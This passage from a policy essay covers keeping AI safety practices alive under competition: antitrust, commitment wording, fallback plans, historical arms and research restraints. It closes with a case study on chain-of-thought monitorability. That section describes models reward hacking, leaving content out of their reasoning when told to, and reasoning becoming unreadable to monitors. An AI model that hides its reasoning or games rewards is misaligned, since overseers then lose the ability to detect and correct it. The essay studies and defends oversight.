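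Cooperation unravels much more slowly than the theory predicts. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel, in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played many games of four or eight rounds and knew the length in advance. Players tended to settle on cooperating up to some round and defecting after it. With experience they began defecting earlier, as the theory predicts, but the change was gradual. How much people cooperated at the start also depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, which should not matter if everyone reasons back from the end.

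So a known end date doesn't necessarily destroy a practice at once. But the players were risking small sums, and companies have strategists who can work backwards from the end date. The effect of experience is a particular worry for anyone defending several practices in succession, because companies that saw a rival abandon the last one early may abandon the next one even earlier.

### What competition law allows

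Companies that agree with each other to keep a safety practice may break antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without examining their effects, and that these usually include agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement to pause development could look like a limit on output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

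Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work, and all resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what obliges the developers to follow the scheme.

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
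|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable, since a court may condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Unclear, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
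| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying |

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 is testing the limits of voluntary action. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

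The plaintiffs' evidence consists of the kind of statement that creates common knowledge, though their claims are unproven and the companies may win. A company can reduce its legal risk by deciding alone, recording its own reasons, and not presenting its promise as an offer for a named rival to accept. Practices that don't restrict anyone's output, such as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025, should also carry less legal risk than a joint pause.

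A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely to arrive in time to help. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission had already questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrower bill in July. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes it as an exemption for sharing information about threats, which would help companies report incidents to one another but would not cover a joint pause.

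Official guidance is a more realistic aim. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. Several suggested the Justice Department's business review letters, which tell companies how it regards a plan before they carry it out. One stressed that replies should be prompt. Another cited a Supreme Court decision in doubting that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. If that is right, the rule of reason protects a joint pause less than its name suggests. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate over a waiver implies. Companies that want to defend a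 practice together should ask for a letter at the start, because the practice may be abandoned before a slow reply arrives.

### Contracts and law

A contract is harder to abandon than a public promise because the other party has a right to enforce it. A hospital or government department that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep testing new versions, to report incidents, and to give notice before stopping either. Such a contract can survive a change of management, and it is less likely to trouble competition authorities than a contract between rivals. But it expires, and the customer may not care enough to enforce it.

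A law that requires the practice removes the antitrust problem for companies that comply, as Felstead's last case shows. Defenders should draft it while the practice is still in force. The voluntary version can be milder than the law, like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Parekh (2026), relaying Reuters in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the waiting period and its training delay. This suggests that investors did not think the measures ruinous, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. If the voluntary version is mild, however, legislators may treat 14 days as the most that companies can bear.

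Companies can also influence one another through recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures and has a motive to think well of his company's influence, but the method takes little effort and requires no agreement between competitors.

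### Wording the commitment

A fixed promise, such as "we will not release a model until outsiders have tested it", is the easiest kind to check. Rivals know what to expect and can tell when the company has broken it. But the company has to keep the promise even if everyone else abandons the practice, and it may respond by dropping the promise, as Anthropic did when it moved from promises to published goals.

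A promise that depends on what rivals do avoids that burden. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. No company would begin if each waited for the others. The wording also leaves open which companies count as near the frontier and who would verify what they did, and "expect" makes it closer to a forecast than a promise.

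In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that one company stop work on new capabilities, define the pause on its own terms, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others do not follow. Irving also disputes the idea that conditional promises are always easier to get than a pause, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which they tend not to do. Limiting the length of a pause limits how much the first company can lose by pausing. The length should depend on how long rivals need to respond, since a two-week pause gives them almost no time.

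A published target, such as testing every model for two weeks by next spring, is a weaker commitment. A company that misses it may be embarrassed but has not broken a promise, so rivals have nothing definite to respond to. Targets suit practices whose burden nobody knows yet, including disclosing how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. A fixed promise is usually better for a practice that adds little burden and protects people from the company's own models. Conditional promises make most sense for burdensome practices that work only if nearly everyone follows them.

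Any if-then commitment also needs a trigger that people can recognise. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close, so the lack of clear criteria is a more basic problem than the risk that OpenAI will change them.

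A company also needs a legitimate way to amend its commitment, as one commenter in the 2025 discussion suggested, because a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing or a better safeguard may appear. But if the company can amend the commitment whenever it likes, it has committed to little more than following the amendment procedure.

A notice period recovers much of the lost strength. Suppose a company must announce an amendment 90 days before it takes effect, publish its reasons and an outside reviewer's opinion, and apply the old rule to any model that has already reached the threshold. The last condition would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where the company announced a rewrite of its framework just as a threshold had begun to slow its work. In the game above, a notice period long enough for the rival to respond removes the profit from leaving, because a company that drops the practice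 goes straight from a payoff of 3 to 1 without collecting 5. The company could still break the notice rule, but waiting 90 days is easier than holding back indefinitely.

### Fallback positions and triggers

A fallback position is a weaker safeguard that the defenders have prepared in advance. If they are defending 30 days of outside testing before each release, their plan might look like this.

| Position | Retreat to the next position when | Prepare beforehand |
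|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test each model for 30 days before release | Two of the four main rivals release models without outside tests in the same quarter | A ten-day set of tests that evaluators have tried on a real model |
| Outsiders test for ten days before release and continue afterwards | The company's board refuses to delay a release for the tests | A format for publishing the company's own results, and access for outsiders to check them |
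| The company runs the tests, and outsiders check the results after release | No further retreat: hold until a law requires outside tests | A draft of that law |

Preparation has to start early. If the ten-day tests take three months to develop and the hazard rate is 10 per cent a month, there is a 27 per cent chance that the company will abandon the 30-day tests before the fallback is ready. With a hazard rate of 4 per cent, the chance is still 12 per cent.

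The defenders should write down the triggers before they are under pressure, and name who decides that one has occurred. At Taejon, news of the roadblock apparently never reached Dean. In a company, the engineer who notices that the tests no longer work should be able to reach the person who can order the retreat, and whoever can order it should not be in charge of the product launch. Triggers should also be hard for the company to set off for its own convenience. "When the practice becomes too expensive" is a poor trigger, because the company itself calculates the expense.

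### Whether to say that they expect to lose

Announcing an end date could lead those who follow the practice to start abandoning it early. But saying nothing can waste the time the defence was meant to gain, if regulators think the practice is secure and put off the law that should replace it.

Honestly forecasting that a practice will end often undermines its defence less than it seems to, because such a forecast seldom includes a date. If the practice has a 4 per cent chance of ending in any given month, defenders can truthfully say that competition will probably end it within three years and that they do not know when, and they can explain what would help it last longer. This warns regulators without giving rivals a known end date, which could be a reason to abandon the practice sooner.

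A company that has already decided to drop the practice at its next launch cannot honestly say that the practice's future there is uncertain. It should announce the decision, even though its rivals may then drop the practice sooner. The experiments suggest that they might not all do so at once, but the company should be honest even if they would. People who rely on the practice need time to protect themselves in other ways, and a lawsuit could later expose internal plans that contradict the company's assurances.

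Campaigners do not control the practice, so they have more freedom and need not publish every estimate they make. But they should not call the practice secure when they think it is failing, and they should answer honestly and directly if a legislator or funder asks. The staff who maintain the practice should also be told the forecast, what the extra time is for, and the fallback plan, so that they do not mistake a planned move to ten-day tests for the end of outside testing.

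## How delaying actions fail, and the signs of each failure

A well-planned delaying action can still fail, sometimes in ways that leave people worse off than if nobody had defended the practice. AI safety practices are too new for us to have seen how such failures develop over years, but governments have temporarily restrained other dangerous activities, and three of those restraints are documented well enough to learn from.

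### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons, and fear of radioactive fallout was spreading. The Soviet government announced in March that it was stopping its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the others did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries fitted in last-minute tests before the talks began, as Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The moratorium held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

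The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 55 tests worldwide in 1957, 116 in 1958, none in 1959, three in 1960 (all French), 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, which is still the record. Despite the apparent rebound in 1961 and 1962, the four years from 1959 to 1962 average 63 tests a year, only a little above the figure for 1957 and well below the figure for 1958, which the rush before the deadline had inflated. But these counts don't show how large the later explosions were. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), 1961 and 1962 account for 77 per cent of the total energy released by more than 460 tests in Kazakhstan, and they brought the worst fallout pollution in history.

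The moratorium brought nearly three years with very little new fallout. It also gave negotiators time to find out that they could not agree on inspection. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to check whether they were earthquakes or underground tests, but the Soviet Union would accept very few visits. A treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space did not need those visits. The United States suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, and the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August.

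Without the moratorium, the superpowers would probably have kept setting off dozens of test explosions a year through 1959 and 1960. The Berlin crisis and the generals' demands for tests would still have existed in 1961, so a year of very heavy testing might have come anyway. The moratorium's collapse made 1961 and 1962 worse than the years before it, but by the end of 1963 the superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere. Nobody can say how much the moratorium, alarm at the burst of tests, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 each contributed to that.

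### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), the treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons each, held Japan's total to 60 per cent of Britain's or America's, and stopped new battleship construction for ten years. It also limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons each, but set no limit on their number.

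Navies responded by building the most powerful cruisers the rules allowed. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, says the treaty limits almost entirely determined the design of these "Washington" cruisers. By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser-building race, but another treaty, signed in London in 1930, prevented it by limiting the totals. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later.

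The system kept fleets smaller and cheaper for more than a decade, though people disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway. Matthew Costlow, a defence analyst, argues that the Washington treaty followed political trends already under way. In 1919, for example, the British government had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and deep cuts to the navy followed. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, credits the treaty with stopping an arms race that was already developing. Budgets would probably have fallen without the treaty, but perhaps not in every country at the same time. It obliged the United States to scrap 30 existing or planned battleships and battlecruisers, Britain 23 and Japan 17, and each would have hesitated to do that alone.

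Japan went on to build battleships of 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. But it is hard to blame the treaty's collapse for the naval race of the late 1930s, since Japanese and German ambitions explain both. The years of restraint did do lasting harm to British industry. With so few orders, some shipbuilders closed or turned to merchant vessels, and the country lost much of its capacity to make naval guns and armour.

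### Virus research, 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the American government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), officials assessed the risks and benefits during the pause, which ended on 19 December 2017 when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

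This restraint came closest of the three to working as planned, because it ended when its replacement was ready. But the replacement was modest, and some experts thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, lists only four projects reviewed under the framework. Reviewers approved two with changes and found the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable. The approved projects had won their funding before the pause and did not get it back for this work until 2019, so a three-year pause delayed them by more than four years.

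Without the pause, those two projects would probably have gone ahead without the changes. Some review would still have taken place, because the government already had rules for experiments that made one kind of bird flu spread between mammals. Approvals did not surge when the pause ended. In July 2026 a new policy went much further and ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports objections from the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the policy to make it harder to respond to outbreaks. A pandemic and a change of government came between the 2014 pause and this policy, so the pause should not be credited or blamed for it.

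### Spent credibility and wasted time

A campaign that stakes its whole reputation on one practice has little left when that practice is abandoned. It has used up its political influence, and its staff may not know how to defend anything else.

Japan's liberal government came close to this in 1930. The army, the navy and the nationalists all opposed the London treaty, so the government promised the navy more money to get it through. Hall writes that in the crisis that followed, control of the navy passed from the civilian government to the naval command. The treaty was not the only cause, since the Depression was already weakening the liberals. Japan renounced the treaty four years later, and the liberals had lost the authority they would have needed to defend any later agreement.

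The sign that a campaign has committed too much to one safeguard is that its members cannot name the next one they would defend, or treat the question as disloyal. The American test-ban negotiators avoided this by keeping the partial ban available for four years while asking for a broader one. Defenders of an AI practice could reserve perhaps a third of their staff and public attention for other safeguards from the start.

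Time can also be wasted while everyone is busy. The Geneva talks lasted from late 1958 to early 1962, and both sides moved. The usual American demand was 20 inspections a year, and by early 1963 Kennedy would consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept two or three. But he hated the whole idea of foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Another year of talks was unlikely to overcome that objection, even though the remaining gap looks small.

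Defenders of a practice should ask whether more time would remove the obstacle to the replacement they are developing. A milestone that slips once may only need more staff. If it slips twice because somebody powerful opposes the replacement, the defenders should switch to one that does not need that person's consent.

### A practice that no longer does anything

After Japan left, the remaining powers negotiated a new naval treaty in 1936, and over the next two years they persuaded most of Europe to join. Hall concludes that these agreements changed no one's behavior, because the terms "permitted their signatories to do what they wished". Each exception had seemed a reasonable concession to keep one more country in.

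An AI practice can fail in the same way. A company might keep testing models for deception after the models have learned to recognise the test, or keep a safety committee whose objections never delay a launch. The company breaks no promise in either case, so this failure is harder to spot than a breach.

Counting how often a practice changes a decision can mislead. Four reviews under the virus-research framework might mean that laboratories had stopped proposing dangerous work, or that funding agencies were referring too few projects. Defenders can learn more by giving the evaluators a model with a known flaw, or by planting a proposal that ought to be referred, and checking whether it is caught. If the practice fails and nobody will repair it, the defenders should say publicly that it has ended, since a practice that no longer works still uses up staff time and goodwill.

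Even an empty agreement can have useful side effects. Hall suggests that Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which did nothing to limit the German fleet, may have helped Britain by setting a target size for that fleet that Britain did not fear. Britain could then spend money on aircraft that might have gone into more battleships. The AI equivalent would be a practice that no longer protects anyone directly but still makes companies publish accurate figures about their models.

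A practice can also work exactly as written while the danger shifts to a similar activity it doesn't cover, as happened with cruisers after 1922 and underground nuclear tests after 1963. Jared Kaplan worries that a limit on perplexity would similarly push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Whoever monitors a restraint should therefore also monitor the most similar activity that it leaves unrestricted.

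### Rebound

The nuclear figures are the best evidence that a restraint can end in a burst, but AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* is the best evidence against expecting one. It looked through several hundred graphs for cases where something outside a technology halted its progress and progress then accelerated to catch up with the old trend, and found no good example.

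The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly moved from 1939 to 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other uses, but engineers kept improving jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the earlier trend. Alcohol is a weaker test. When the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it began.

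AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, as the virus-research framework illustrates. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again. If the restrained industry was a major buyer of some input, that input also improves more slowly.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a copy of the same essay, proposed the Washington treaty as a counterexample because the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The essay's author checked and found that the available tonnage data were wrong by a factor of ten in places. A naval historian gave the simpler answer that the United States was at war and would have built many ships whatever it had signed.

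A reader of the AI Impacts post made a stronger objection. Progress in many technologies is limited by research into them, which stops during a pause, but progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. This matters more the longer the pause lasts. If the computing power a developer can afford triples every year, its first training run after a six-month pause could use 1.7 times as much as its last one, and after a two-year pause, nine times as much. The developer would be no further ahead than if it had never paused, but people would have to adjust to the change all at once.

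The nuclear burst was in activity, whereas AI Impacts was looking for jumps in performance. A pause in AI training could lead to either. Very little builds up during a promise of outside testing that could cause a rebound later, so defenders of the promise can assume that the harm from a rebound, *K* in the earlier model, is small. Defenders of a pause in training should assume a larger *K*. For readable reasoning, *K* is somewhere in between, because researchers can keep improving unreadable architectures while developers refrain from using them.

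Companies preparing to rebound tend to stockpile chips, queue up postponed experiments, or schedule launches for the week after a restraint ends. The best protection is to end the restraint in stages, for instance by letting the largest permitted training run double every three months. Companies may also hurry to start large runs before a pause begins, as countries rushed to test nuclear weapons before the 1958 testing moratorium. A pause that covers runs already under way removes most of the reason to hurry.

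### False assurance

Burr and Montford call the 1963 treaty a significant success for public health. They also point out that, by making underground tests routine, it helped both superpowers develop weapons even as it eased the world's anxiety about fallout. More than 1,400 of the 2,056 nuclear tests that the Arms Control Association counts took place after 1963. Diplomats did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

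The negotiators may still have been right to accept the partial ban. A complete ban was out of reach that summer because of the dispute over inspections, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in any case. Fallout had frightened the public in a way that underground tests did not, so the drop in fallout removed an important source of pressure for a complete ban. Even if people had stayed frightened, the Cold War might have blocked a complete ban for decades.

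After agreeing to naval limits between the wars, Britain and the United States kept expecting the next conference to cut fleets further and postponed building ships. The British Treasury used each coming conference to argue against spending. Hall observes that this ignored how long ships take to build and how quickly international politics can change.

Regulators who expect companies' safety practices to hold may make the same mistake. The clearest sign is that an official cites the practice as a reason not to legislate. A less obvious sign is that funders stop paying for work on the replacement. Whenever defenders report that the practice is working, they can reduce the risk by also publishing a list of what it does not cover and the date by which something else must cover it. This will make the practice look weaker than its supporters would like.

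### Careful actors fall behind, and others follow the first to leave

Hall was grateful that no treaty of the 1930s limited the size of the democracies' fleets but not the aggressors', because such a treaty might have seriously hampered the democracies' rearmament. A careful AI company runs a similar risk if it is the only one to keep a burdensome practice, since customers and researchers may move to companies that have dropped it. It can measure these losses and should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept.

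One remedy is the "escalator clause" used in naval treaties, which lets a country exceed a limit by a set amount if a country outside the treaty exceeds it. A company could similarly write its first fallback position, such as the ten-day outside tests, into the promise itself. It could then respond to rivals without abandoning the practice.

Restraint can benefit some of those who accept it. Naval Gazing notes that the Washington treaty allowed Japan far more tonnage, relative to its rivals, than Japan could have built in an open race. Companies that are behind in AI are worth approaching first, because they may likewise gain from a limit that holds the leaders back.

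When one party leaves, others may follow within days. The United States resumed underground tests about two weeks after the Soviet Union did. The Pentagon had been pressing for this for years, so the Soviet tests gave it an excuse as well as a reason. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that the British government, by contrast, was very reluctant to resume, and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Britain still agreed to test in partnership with the Americans.

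Exceptions spread in a similar way. In 1936 the Soviet Union demanded larger guns and more heavy cruisers as a condition of joining the naval agreements. Germany would not accept a cruiser fleet weaker than the Soviet one, and British officials feared that France, Italy and the United States would build more in turn.

When a company retreats from a practice, as Anthropic did when it repealed its pledge to pause, defenders need to know which of its rivals already wanted to abandon the practice. They can find out beforehand by watching for companies that have started asking for a "level playing field" or questioning the practice's value. A rival that was looking for an excuse will probably abandon it too, and defenders' effort is better spent on a fallback that the rival would accept. A company that is reluctant to follow, as Britain was in 1961, may keep the practice if somebody asks it to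 reaffirm the practice at once and shows that the first company's reasons don't apply to it.

### What carries over to AI

These restraints went wrong mostly because of incentives that AI companies share. Rivals shift their competition to whatever a rule leaves unrestricted, the public feels relieved and loses interest, and negotiators grant exceptions to keep people in the talks. But three cases are too few to show how often each failure happens, and their timing does not apply to AI at all.

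The test moratorium lasted about 34 months, and officials took even longer to write the virus-research framework. METR currently estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow several hundredfold in 34 months. Anyone defending an AI practice should check for these signs at every major model release, because a practice could be adopted and abandoned between annual reviews.

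Secrecy is also easier for an AI company than for a government developing weapons. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away. Governments have still tried to hide weapons projects, as Japan did in May 1936 when it falsely denied that it was designing a giant battleship. A company that stops checking its models' reasoning leaves nothing for outsiders to detect, so the warning has to come from staff or from evaluators working inside the company.

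The virus-research pause depended on the government funding the research. Even the stricter policy of 2026 covers only federally supported work, and a working group is still considering what to do about private research. The leading AI companies raise most of their own money, so a government would need a law, or its power as a large customer, to achieve what the health department did with grants. Private companies are easier to deal with than rival states in one respect, because a single government can make rules for all the companies in its territory, while no authority could do this for the navies of 1922.

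Closed shipyards take years to reopen, which slowed rearmament after the naval treaties. An AI company that has paused training still has its chips and code and could start again within days, so a rebound could come much faster in AI than it did with navies.

| Failure | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All credibility rests on one practice | Defenders cannot name the next safeguard they would defend | Reserve staff and attention for other safeguards from the start |
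| Nobody uses the time | A milestone slips twice for the same reason | Switch to a replacement that avoids the obstacle |
| The practice survives but no longer protects | Evaluators miss a planted flaw, or the danger moves to something the rule leaves free | Repair the practice or announce that it has ended |
| Rebound | Companies stockpile chips or schedule launches for the week after the restraint ends | End the restraint in stages |
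| False assurance | Officials cite the practice as a reason not to legislate | Publish what it does not cover, with a date for the next step |
| Careful companies lose influence | Customers and researchers move to companies that dropped the practice | Write in a limited, automatic relaxation |
| One retreat excuses others | Rivals begin asking for a "level playing field" | Ask reluctant rivals to reaffirm at once, and offer the rest a fallback |

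## Case: keeping model reasoning readable

A developer may decide to stop keeping its models' reasoning readable, as companies have abandoned other practices. It could also lose the ability to read that reasoning without breaking any promise, because its models may change until what they write no longer reveals much. Anyone defending the practice has to plan for both possibilities.

In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well they can tell this by reading what a model writes before it answers.

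### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing each one by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from the layers below it, including results for earlier tokens. Results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text, when the model writes a token and then reads it in at the bottom of the stack.

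Korbak, Balesni and colleagues base their case on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the position paper that prompted that year's discussion. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can do in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought, using it as working memory. For example, if a model has 100 layers and each can do one step, a calculation of 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before needs ten passes through the layers, with something written down between passes.

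Models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and tend to use the chain of thought much as people use language. This makes it more likely that people can understand what a model writes, though it could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Models also often write out their reasoning on easier tasks that they could do without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from the need to write on harder tasks, because a change in training can weaken the habit fairly easily, while the need lasts as long as the task is too hard for the model to do without text.

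Readable reasoning is especially useful to overseers when nobody has graded it, because it can then include things that training has removed from the answers. Models that cheat on a task often write about it openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In early 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that they used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor the company's most advanced model for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. So a weaker model can usefully monitor a stronger one, at least on coding tasks and when the stronger one writes plainly.

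Staff also read the reasoning to find broken tests and to notice when a model is behaving well because it has recognised a test. But harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on any task the model could do without writing out its reasoning, and some harmful actions need very little thought.

### How readability can fail

Grading the reasoning is the most direct way to make it unreliable. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less, and the developer cannot easily tell which it did. Milder preferences, for short, tidy or inoffensive reasoning, may have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show the reasoning to users, partly because a company whose customers can read it will want it to look respectable. They also acknowledged that grading the reasoning might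 make models substantially safer, the same possibility that divided safety researchers over process-based training.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded does not fully protect it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports experiments in which this happened. Pressure can also build up over several training runs if staff keep using the reasoning to decide what to fix.

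Reasoning can drift away from plain language too. Until recently, models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't tie the reasoning to human language, so a model may settle on whatever notation gets it to the answer. In 2025, published excerpts from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, included passages that were hard to decipher. Developers can resist the drift, but rewarding clear prose to do so means grading the reasoning again.

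Another remedy is to penalise a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. The model's reasoning matched its actions only in the run without such a penalty. The researchers call the work preliminary, and two runs prove very little, but a penalty meant to prevent drift could make the reasoning less honest.

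Latent reasoning is the most radical threat to readable reasoning. Some experimental architectures feed a model's internal activations back into its first layer, so the model can work through many steps without writing anything. Grading and drift mostly weaken the model's habit of writing useful reasoning, but a latent architecture removes the need to write it, which protected readability more than the habit did.

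### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models are poor at following instructions about what their own reasoning should contain, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. This was good news because a model with little control over its reasoning is less likely to be able to hide anything there. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out in the autumn that it scored higher on OpenAI's test than any model released since. Nobody had noticed when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

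By November OpenAI was less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied controllability and how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Models that predict text better, or that have certain changes to their architecture, reason better without writing. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

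Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. If it also makes written reasoning less necessary, ordinary progress will make models' reasoning less readable, even at a company that keeps all its promises about grading and architecture.

In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might degrade. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, when models had to solve mathematics problems without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before solved problems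 that would take about six.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over very long texts. AISI had no data on how often models do this without being told to. Google and OpenAI each reported that their newest models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

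### Grading by accident

Some of the damage has come from mistakes. During training, a grader, often another AI model, scores a record of each attempt at a task. If the record includes the chain of thought, the score can depend on it, even if the company didn't intend it to.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such cases at Anthropic. (Redwood researches how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy.) In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to graders in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to hide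 the reasoning from graders.

Redwood thinks that someone who inspected 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8 per cent error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about 0.02 per cent. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It adds that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority at Anthropic, because the company did not rely much on it in its risk report. For a forecaster, that is a sign that Anthropic was only weakly committed to the practice.

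In the same piece, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect this kind of grading, ran it on past training, and found that the company had made the same mistake. Until then, both OpenAI and Redwood, a well-informed outside group, had been wrong about OpenAI's record. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories (the full records of a model's attempts).

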